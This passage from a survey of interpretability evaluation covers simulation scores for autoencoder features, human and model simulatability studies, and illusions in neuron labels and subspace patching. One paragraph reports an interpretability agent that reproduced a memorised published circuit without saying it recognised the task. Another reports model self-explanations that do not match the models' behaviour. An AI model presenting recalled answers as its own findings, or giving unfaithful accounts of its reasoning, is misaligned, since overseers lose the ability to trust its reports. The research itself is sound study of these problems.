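| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Rewording a description barely changes its simulation score, but drawing new examples changes the ranking of features almost completely. The ten features that scored best on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores were steadier, staying between 0.567 and 0.705 across the four collections of texts.

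This matters because the scores are often used to compare types of sparse autoencoder. The random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Van der Ben and colleagues call these shares approximate, and they tested only one layer of each model and one scoring model. Unlike the variation from the random draw, some of the variation between collections of texts could be real, since a feature for programming terms would rarely activate on Wikipedia.

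Another weakness of averages is that they usually count every feature equally, even though a few features contribute much more activation than the rest. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of autoencoders and found that the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The features that contributed most were also less interpretable than the others, so an average over all features overstates how interpretable an autoencoder is in use.

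### Descriptions of an untrained model

Even an accurate and repeatable score may have little to do with what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. The copies can't do anything useful with language, yet in many settings, especially in the larger models, descriptions of their features had fuzzing scores similar to those of the trained models' features. Scores fell to about chance only when they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

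The descriptions of features in the random models may be correct. Many of these features seem to respond to a single token, and a random network can preserve enough of its input for such features to exist. "Activates on the word 'music'" would then be correct and easy to use. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which fits the idea that they represent something more abstract, but the fuzzing score didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues recommend random models as a routine baseline.

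### Leaving out the description

A low score can mean that a feature has no clear pattern, or that it has one and the description doesn't capture it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separate these possibilities by testing features without descriptions. In their main test, intruder detection, a person or a language model sees five excerpts, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

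They tested 56 features from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and served as the human subjects themselves. They picked the right excerpt 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each feature correlated with theirs at 0.84. Two human labellers correlated at a similar 0.87 on a smaller set, though Claude agreed less with one of them (0.69) than with the other (0.86). Claude also tended to do worse than the people, so it wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see.

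A faster measure uses a small model to turn each excerpt into a vector, then checks whether the excerpts that activate a feature are more similar to each other than to other text. Its correlation with the human results was only 0.48. Paulo and Belrose think this is partly because the small model gives too little weight to the token on which the feature activates.

Intruder detection shows that a feature has a recognisable pattern, even if the pattern is hard to put into words. It doesn't replace testing descriptions, because anyone labelling a node in a graph still needs one.

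### Describing what a feature does to the output

All the tests since Huang and colleagues' interventions concern the text that activates a feature. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats how the input activates a neuron and how the neuron affects the output as separate things to explain, and each may need its own description.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on text about business and financial competition, but makes the model write about war when amplified. Together, these observations suggest a feature for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither observation would reveal alone.

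One way to test a description against a feature's effects is to amplify the feature while the model writes text, and do the same with two random features. A language model then has to choose which of the three sets of texts matches the description, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. For one group of features in Gemma 2 2B, descriptions based on activating text passed 49.2% of the time, and descriptions based on the tokens that the feature's direction promotes passed 56.5% of the time. Descriptions based on activating text usually did better on tests of what activates a feature, and descriptions that combined the two kinds of evidence generally did best on both types of test. *From Input to Output* (2026) develops this into an agent that describes and scores both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output.

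A good score for describing a feature's inputs isn't a sign of a good score for describing its effects. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores, which test descriptions of inputs, and a score for how well a description fits a feature's effects. One feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model write words about reputation, but had no simple description in terms of its inputs. When amplifying features to change a model's behaviour, it is probably better to choose them by their effects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features chosen this way worked much better than features that only activated on the relevant words.

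### What a high simulation score supports

A simulation score measures the simulatability of one neuron or feature rather than the whole model, usually with a language model making the predictions instead of a person. Like any test of simulatability, it needs a baseline, such as Chen's shuffled descriptions. A score of 0.33 against a baseline of 0.01 is better evidence for a description than a score of 0.8 with no baseline.

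The score is somewhat related to plausibility. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues found that people preferred the descriptions that scored well. The researchers had checked this in case GPT-4 was passing information to itself in a form that people couldn't interpret. But a convincing description can still score badly, as "days of the week" might on a fairer sample of text.

A high score is evidence that an explanation is faithful about when a neuron activates, on text like the test text. A test with a baseline, a second sample of examples and some near misses such as "2001" could reasonably support the claim that a neuron responds to the year 2000. Showing that the model uses the neuron to work out dates would require intervening on it. Each arrow in an attribution graph is a claim of this second kind, because it describes the effect of one feature on another. A label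 tested only on text that activates the feature is therefore better evidence about why the feature is in the graph than about what its outgoing arrows mean.

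## Do explanations help people predict what a language model will do?

In experiments, explanations have usually improved people's predictions of a model's output only slightly, or not measurably. Language models used in place of people gain more from explanations, but they can also score well without using them. Nearly all of this evidence concerns heat-maps, similar summaries of the input, and explanations that models write about themselves. Almost no studies have tested whether a circuit helps to predict a model's behavior.

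### How to measure what an explanation adds

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had participants make the same predictions twice, first without explanations as a baseline and then with them.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 inputs with the right answers and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. They never saw explanations for the new inputs, because many explanations reveal the output. LIME explanations, for instance, include the model's predicted probability.

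In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the right answer, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input, and had to predict the model's output for the altered version. In the second round, they also saw an explanation, but only of the model's prediction for the original input.

Participants might also predict the model's answers by solving the task themselves, since a good model is usually right. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs so that the model was right on only half of them. In the counterfactual test, half the alterations changed the model's prediction. Participants had to answer every question, because an explanation that covers only a few cases would seem more helpful than it is if people could skip the rest.

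In the forward test, participants study the 16 examples again when the explanations appear, so any improvement could come partly from the extra study.

### Students, film reviews and incomes

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 responses. The models were two small neural networks, neither of them a transformer. One predicted whether film reviews were positive, and the other used a table of facts about a person to predict whether they earned more than \$50,000 a year.

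Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME scores the most important words or facts. Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction rarely changes, such as the presence of a certain word. The prototype method shows a known example that the model treats as similar, and the decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the prediction flips. The composite method combines the other four. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

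| Method | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two combine both models. Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant, those for LIME on incomes and for prototypes in the counterfactual test. Their 95% confidence intervals were wide, at roughly 2 to 20 points and 1 to 18 points. At the usual 5% level, about one in 20 comparisons would look significant by chance.

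Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the composite method got the highest ratings for both models, although the composite didn't clearly improve predictions for either. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. This doesn't rule out a relationship, as Hase and Bansal point out, but we can't assume that explanations people find convincing will help them predict what a model does.

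In one of their failures, the model had called a review of "a bittersweet film" positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as its rule. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes, and the model called it negative. Anchor's rule may well have been true, but it applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help with the altered one. Like a high sufficiency score in an erasure test, the rule showed what was enough for the prediction but not what the prediction depended on.

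### Even a linear model was hard to predict

Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (*Explain, Edit, and Understand*, 2021) gave people much more practice and tested them after every second training example. They had 173 crowdworkers predict whether a model would call a hotel review genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at spotting fake reviews, while the models are nearly 90% accurate, so participants could not reliably predict a model's answer by judging the review themselves. After each training guess, participants could rewrite the review and watch the model's prediction and the highlighted words change. On average, participants saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

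One of the models was linear, meaning it adds up a weight for each word. Participants who saw these weights in training predicted 54.5% of its outputs, compared with 53.1% for a control group without explanations. The other model was BERT. Participants predicted 57.1% of its outputs without explanations and between 55.7% and 60.5% with four kinds of explanation. None of these differences was significant.

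Arora and colleagues also asked participants to edit reviews so that the model became less confident, without changing the experience described. The most helpful explanation combined a list of influential words with highlights, both from a linear model trained to imitate BERT. People who had trained with it flipped BERT's prediction 31.6% of the time on test reviews shown without explanations, compared with 12.4% for the control group, but they were no better at predicting BERT's output. Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few associations they can use in editing without understanding how everything in a review combines.

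### Counterfactual simulatability

An explanation in words can be easier to apply to a new case. If a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, built a test on such expectations. (The first author here is Yanda Chen.)

They start with a question, the model's answer and the model's explanation. A language model then writes follow-up questions to which the explanation might apply. People decide whether the explanation implies an answer to each one, and they discard the questions that it leaves open. The score, called precision, is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the implied answer:

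$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h_e(x') = o_{x'}\right]$$

Here $C^*$ is the set of remaining questions, $h_e(x')$ is the answer a person infers from explanation $e$, and $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual answer. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If the explanation implies answers to five questions and the model gives four of those answers, precision is 80%.

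On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, and GPT-3.5's had a precision of about 77%. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but it answered no when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there.

To check that the test could recognise bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made a model argue for the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. They also had people rate the explanations' plausibility. These ratings had a correlation of 0.012 with precision, while different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.388. They warn that training models to write explanations people like may therefore not help people predict the model's behaviour more accurately.

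However, precision has no baseline. A reader might have guessed many of the answers without the explanation, and a score of 84% doesn't show how many.

### Explanations that models write about themselves

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add the missing baseline. Their score is the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

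$\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}$ and $\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$ are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, so NSG is 0.3.

The questions came from seven datasets. In one, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. A predictor then has to say what the same model will decide about another patient from the dataset, whose description differs in at most two respects. Using real cases avoids the odd inputs that automatic edits can produce.

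Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini models that were at the frontier around the start of 2026. Five other language models made the predictions. Explanations improved prediction for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or an NSG of 11% to 37%. The average NSG was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

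In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 7% of cases for frontier models and 15% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B.

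Some predictions will fail however good the explanation is, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Even a predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach an NSG of only 77.8%. The explanations reached 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether these explanations contain information about the particular model by replacing each one with an explanation from a model in a different family (Claude instead of GPT, say) that had given the same answer. NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points; for the GPT-5 family, for example, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. They take the drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But roughly nine tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the other's internal workings.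 Those explanations could still be accurate if the two models reason alike. They could also help just by pointing out which facts matter for the question.

#### When people read them

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well as language models. They had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions before and after seeing its explanation of the original answer. Language models wrote some of the follow-up questions freely, while others came from specific changes to the wording, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

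With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy fell on one of the seven types of follow-up question and did not change on another, so Hong and Roth overstate the human result when they say that explanations consistently improve accuracy. The overall gain is about 15 more correct answers out of 700 (100 questions of each type), which could be chance.

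The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it included a criterion that also determined the answer to the follow-up question. When the follow-up changed a condition that wasn't in GPT-4's explanation, people had no rule to apply. Sometimes they switched from a right answer to a wrong one because of a detail that sounded relevant.

#### Highlights in words

In another study, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared explanations that models write with heat-maps put into words. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about short passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. To make a heat-map readable, a template named the sentence or word that had most influenced the original answer. These are the gains in exactly correct predictions:

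| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most influential word | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Most influential evidence, rewritten by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Model's justification, written after its answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Most influential sentence and words within it | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| Most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning, written before its answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |

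The rewritten versions were more fluent than the templates but much less useful than quoting the sentence. Step-by-step reasoning did best, though much of its benefit wasn't specific to the model that wrote it. Llama 3's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama 3, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models.

In the step-by-step result, the reasoning may also have revealed some answers to the predictor. In one of the two examples that Hong and Roth print, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning includes the statement that the passage doesn't mention any such office, which is very nearly the answer. If this is common, the predictor sometimes only had to copy the answer from the reasoning.

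### Why language models stand in for people

Human studies are small because they are slow and expensive. By my count, the main experiment of Mayne and colleagues required 1.26 million predictions, about 580 times as many responses as Hase and Bansal collected from people. Sun instead trains the predictors, one model with explanations and another without them, and uses the difference in their accuracy to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people.

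Chen and colleagues had some evidence that a language model can stand in for people. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement about what an explanation implied was 0.486 between GPT-4 and people, compared with 0.504 among people. But deciding what an explanation implies is a narrower task than guessing what a model will do. When Hong and Roth's volunteers guessed what a model would do, a language model gave the same yes-or-no answer only about 60% of the time.

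The language models also appeared to benefit far more than the volunteers. Explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for the stronger of two models and 31 for the weaker one, averaged over a larger set of questions. Part of the reason may be that the models' accuracy was low without explanations. On one type of question, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without them, below the 50% expected from random guessing. It could decline to guess, and this probably counted as an error.

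### Predicting the answer without the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a language model can get a good simulation score with no explanation. The model had to simulate text classifiers, which for instance guess a person's profession from a biography or the emotion in a comment. It received only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour.

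As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier was right on half of the test texts and wrong on the rest. A simulator that always gave the true class would therefore score 0.5. On several datasets the simulators scored above 0.7. Even if they matched the classifier on every text it got right, they must also have matched at least 40% of its mistakes:

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$$

Presumably the same texts mislead both the simulators and the classifiers, such as a surgeon's biography that reads like a physician's. Balancing the classifier's right and wrong predictions stops a simulator from succeeding by giving the true answers, but it doesn't help if the simulator tends to make the same mistakes as the classifier.

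Adding explanations changed few predictions. One method of describing the classifier's internal concepts associated dentists with "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the class. The simulator averaged 0.712 on that group of professions with both methods. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate a classifier, even where it disagreed with the classifier, generally lowered its score.

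One remedy is to hide the class names behind labels such as "Class_1", so that the simulator has to learn what they mean. Poché and colleagues tested this with a sham explanation that only named the class. The sham beat every real method, because a simulator told that "Class_0" means "surgeon" can go back to solving the task itself. They recommend including such a sham in any test with hidden names, and using more examples where the model is wrong.

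Three of the four simulators predicted slightly better with explanations, so these results don't show that language models ignore them. The gains were clearest when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger ones might behave differently. Predictors that bypass the explanation are also a bigger problem for scores without a baseline, like Chen and colleagues' precision, than for NSG, which subtracts how well the predictor does without the explanation.

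### Predictions from features, graphs and circuits

No published study seems to test whether people or language models can use a circuit or an attribution graph to predict a model's answers to new prompts. For sets of features, the closest test is ConSim, which Poché and colleagues replicated. Some of its explanations consist of features that a sparse autoencoder learned from a transformer classifier's activations. The simulator receives words typical of each feature and how strongly the feature counts for or against each class, then predicts the classifier's output on new texts. In the replication, these features ranked above the other real methods, but they too added little to the score when class names were visible. They also come from a single point in the classifier, so they don't describe a circuit.

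Work on attribution graphs has tested things other than whether they help people predict a model's answers. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group the features in a graph by what influences them and what they influence. Their system writes a description of each group, and a language model scores it by simulation. Much like a simulation score for a neuron, this tests the description of the group's role. It does not test whether the finished graph would help anyone predict the model's next answer. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a tool that explains a model's components to users, but its user study collected only subjective ratings, which Hase and Bansal's results suggest are a poor substitute for a prediction test.

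The best example of a circuit helping people predict a model's behavior is still from Wang and colleagues' original work on GPT-2 small. In their circuit, the model finds the right name by detecting which name is repeated. They reasoned that it should make more mistakes if both names occur twice, so they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the drink. GPT-2 small then preferred "John" to "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on the ordinary prompts. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23.

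Any extra sentence might have confused the model, so they also tried one that mentioned John again instead. This lowered the error rate slightly, to 0.4%. They had therefore used the circuit to find a specific kind of failure that most readers of the prompt wouldn't expect.

The experiment is incomplete as a simulation study. Wang and colleagues admit that the prompts are simple enough that someone could have found them without the circuit, given enough effort, and they had no comparison group that tried. They also don't fully understand why the prompts work. The circuit was more useful for predicting the direction of the change than for predicting the model's answers. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" on 76.6% of the altered prompts, so someone who ignored the circuit and always guessed "Mary" would have been right more often than someone who always predicted an error.

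The editing task from Arora, Pruthi and colleagues could provide the missing comparison. One group would get the circuit, another would get only examples of GPT-2 small's answers, and both would try to write prompts that the model gets wrong.

### A kind of faithfulness, or usefulness?

Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness. On their account, an explanation is faithful if someone or something can use it to predict the model's outputs, and simulatable if a person can. A copy of the model's weights would then be perfectly faithful, since a computer could use it to run the model, but not simulatable. Mayne and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model does on related inputs.

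This account makes faithfulness depend on outputs, so it has the same weakness as fidelity. According to *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), a study of what experiments can establish about a network's computation, behaviour alone can't distinguish two implementations, but a recording from inside the network may. A reader's correct predictions are also behavioural evidence, so they support an explanation's description of the mechanism only to the extent that other descriptions would have led to different predictions.

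Several explanations that proved useful in these experiments are doubtful as descriptions of the mechanism. The word list that helped people manipulate BERT came from a linear model, but BERT doesn't work by adding up one weight per word. Explanations by a model from one family helped to predict models from another. Poché and colleagues' sham explanation got the best score of all, though it contained no information about how the classifier works.

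For these reasons, it seems better to treat simulatability as a measure of usefulness. Hong and Roth take this view in both papers and say explicitly that an explanation can improve predictions without being faithful.

Wrong predictions can still be evidence against faithfulness, particularly when the explanation states a general rule. GPT-5.2's explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but its answer to the swapped dilemma violated that principle. This at least refutes the rule as a description of how the model handles such dilemmas. The principle may still have played a part in the first answer, because a model may reason differently about two similar inputs, as GPT-2 small seems to do when the order of the names changes. If people can't predict anything from an explanation, it may just be too complicated for them, like the printout of weights.

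### Could a person simulate a circuit?

Lipton's stricter standard requires that a person be able to work through every calculation in reasonable time. People reach their limits quickly. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, including Lipton, describe an experiment in which people could simulate a linear model of house prices with two inputs but not one with eight.

Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 attention heads is already far beyond this. For each token, a head in GPT-2 small multiplies vectors by four tables of weights, each with $768 \times 64 = 49{,}152$ entries. The John and Mary prompt has 14 tokens, so the heads require about

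$$26 \times 4 \times 49{,}152 \times 14 \approx 72 \text{ million}$$

multiplications. At one per second, without sleep, this would take more than two years. The MLPs, which the circuit's ablation tests left running, would add about 25 more. A circuit of thousands of edges doesn't avoid this work, because every edge carries a vector that somebody has to compute.

By contrast, the same circuit is easy to simulate in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense. A person can apply the rule "find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other" in a few seconds. But this rule is a summary that leaves out the negative heads, the backup heads and whatever makes GPT-2 small answer correctly on most prompts where both names are repeated. A test of whether people can predict the model would therefore mostly evaluate the summary, whereas the ablation scores were measured on the 26 heads.

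## Can a mechanistic explanation be convincing and wrong?

A mechanistic explanation can be convincing and wrong even after it has passed a causal test. Researchers who study circuits rarely mention plausibility, but they rely on their sense of what looks right when they name a feature, merge several features into one node, choose which examples to publish, or compare a new result with an older circuit.

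### Labels that look right

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined features that sparse autoencoders had learned from Llama 3.1 8B. A language model had labelled one of these features "references to coffee" after reading text that activated it. The feature activates on "coffee shop" but also on "coffin", because it responds to the token "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, Llama continued a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also activates on text about a photographer setting a camera's exposure.

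Other labels matched how their features behaved. A different coffee feature, from a middle layer, activates on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink. Ronge and colleagues tested only a few features, so they can't say how often labels fail. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern for safety-critical uses. A wrong label can also introduce errors into a simplified graph, because researchers often merge features with similar labels into one node.

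### Published circuits as an answer key

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.1 to build an agent that explains circuits. The agent receives 20 prompts and a list of a circuit's parts, designs experiments on each part, and describes what the part does. Claude then groups parts with similar descriptions. GPT-5 scored the results by matching each description to the roles that human researchers had published for six circuits, including the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that read a fixed set of results and designed no experiments.

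They then found reasons to distrust these scores. Earlier researchers had called head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head in the IOI task. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, and in 150 samples of general text the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The label may still be right for IOI prompts, but an agent that rejected it because of the exceptions would lose marks.

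Claude could also recite the IOI circuit, including the heads and their roles, without running any experiments. This was easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms. To test how much the system relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into the experimental results. Accuracy fell substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. They conclude that memory can't fully explain the scores, though it may have helped when less of the data was scrambled.

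Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human gold labels only partly applies here, because the roles in a published circuit come from experiments on the model. But people interpreted those experiments, and they presumably stopped when they were satisfied with the explanation. Agreement with a published circuit therefore shows that the agent reached a conclusion experts found convincing, which is good evidence about the model only if the experts were right.

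As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues swap the weights of two heads. If the heads do the same job, the model's output should hardly change. They score each grouping of heads from −1 to 1 by how well it fits the results of many such swaps. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28. For a circuit that completes acronyms, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30 and the published one only 0.16. The agent's score was the best of several runs, but it suggests that a grouping can be better than the published one. But the swaps, like ablation scores, don't test the descriptions.

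### One neuron with several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated particular neurons in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, it responded to those that began with a date. In novels, it responded to passages about people taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who saw only one of these collections would have had a convincing label for the neuron.

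Neuron 221 was not unusual, as each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, and in only 14% of the random sets. But when Bolukbasi and colleagues replaced the neurons with random directions in activation space, both annotators found a pattern 82% of the time. A clear pattern in the sentences that most activate a direction is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that direction.

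"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection of text occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction within one region are therefore often neighbours, and so have something in common. In another region, the sentences furthest along the same direction have something different in common. Annotators' mistakes also contribute to the illusion.

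Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one next token may avoid the illusion, because they are likely to promote it in any context. Its examples also come from a deliberately mixed collection of text, though it concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came from only one kind of text.

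### A patch that works through an unused direction

Interventions don't fully solve this problem, even though they test what a direction does and not only what activates it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that an intervention can create an effect that the model doesn't normally produce.

The intervention replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be a component's activations on prompts A and B, and let $v$ be a direction of length 1. Patching from A into B along $v$ gives

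$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v$$

In an invented example, one component of GPT-2 small outputs two numbers. The first number is 1 when Mary's name comes first and −1 when John's does, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 on every normal prompt, though any other value would change the model's answer. Then $h_A = (1, 0)$ and $h_B = (-1, 0)$. The projections of $h_A$ and $h_B$ onto the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ to $h_B$.

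| Patch | Patched activation | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (1, 0) | None |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | None |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | None |
| Diagonal only | (0, 1) | Changes |

The first number contains the information about which name came first, the second produces the patch's effect, and only the diagonal patch connects them. The patch therefore makes the component appear to supply the model with this information. Replacing the component's whole output has no effect, which reveals that the two numbers are otherwise unconnected.

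Researchers often use gradient descent to search for the direction whose patch changes the output most, and this search can find diagonals like this one. Makelov and colleagues found one in GPT-2 small, in an MLP that, according to Wang and colleagues, contributes almost nothing to the IOI circuit. MLPs are especially prone to this problem. Each MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 internal numbers and converts them into 768, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions with no effect on its output. When Makelov and colleagues searched the residual stream instead, they found a direction for the order of the names that held up in further experiments.

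The same effect may explain why, in earlier work, a small change to a layer's weights could alter a fact the model recalled even when the layer didn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to a patch along one direction, so it too can work through a normally unused pathway.

An alternative to calling the diagonal an illusion is to say that the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) both carry the order of the names and that their effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible as a general account, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would then need to contain such a pair.

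Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, summarise a central point of the reply, that a genuine representation can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. If the two activations in the example had been (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the diagonal would naturally describe how the component represents the order of the names, even though later parts ignore the first number. An explanation can therefore use an ignored direction without being wrong. The original example goes wrong because the second number never varies with the order of the names until someone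 patches it.

### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues describe a broader version of the problem, in which the model may use both directions but for unrelated purposes. One direction separates inputs by some property, and the other influences the output. A parasite feature combines the two, which makes the property appear to control the output.

One demonstration uses a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Researchers nevertheless trained an intervention in Pythia-1B that used the subject's gender to change the verb's number.

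Two dimensions are again enough to show how. Suppose the first number is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, the second is −1 for both because both subjects are singular, and a positive second number produces a plural verb. Patching the woman's activation, (1, −1), into the man's, (−1, −1), along the diagonal gives (0, 0), which is on the boundary. No other single direction raises the second number further. But a more flexible linear map can read along one direction and write along another. Suppose it reads the first number plus half the second, and adds 2 to the man's second number for each unit by which the two readings differ. The readings are 0.5 for the woman and −1.5 for the man, a difference of 2, so the map adds 4 and produces (−1, 3), which makes the verb plural.

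Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists if the prompts form tight enough groups, the groups are far enough apart, and the steering direction is reliable enough. In their experiments, patches along one direction worked inconsistently, and slightly more flexible maps worked much better.

The rule about gender and verbs is implausible, but Sutter and colleagues' other main example is more worrying because it looks reasonable. People who add 27 and 64 by hand carry a one, and Mueller and colleagues' benchmark suggests that Llama 3.1 8B may do something similar. If so, replacing the model's carry signal with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional subspace where swaps like this worked well.

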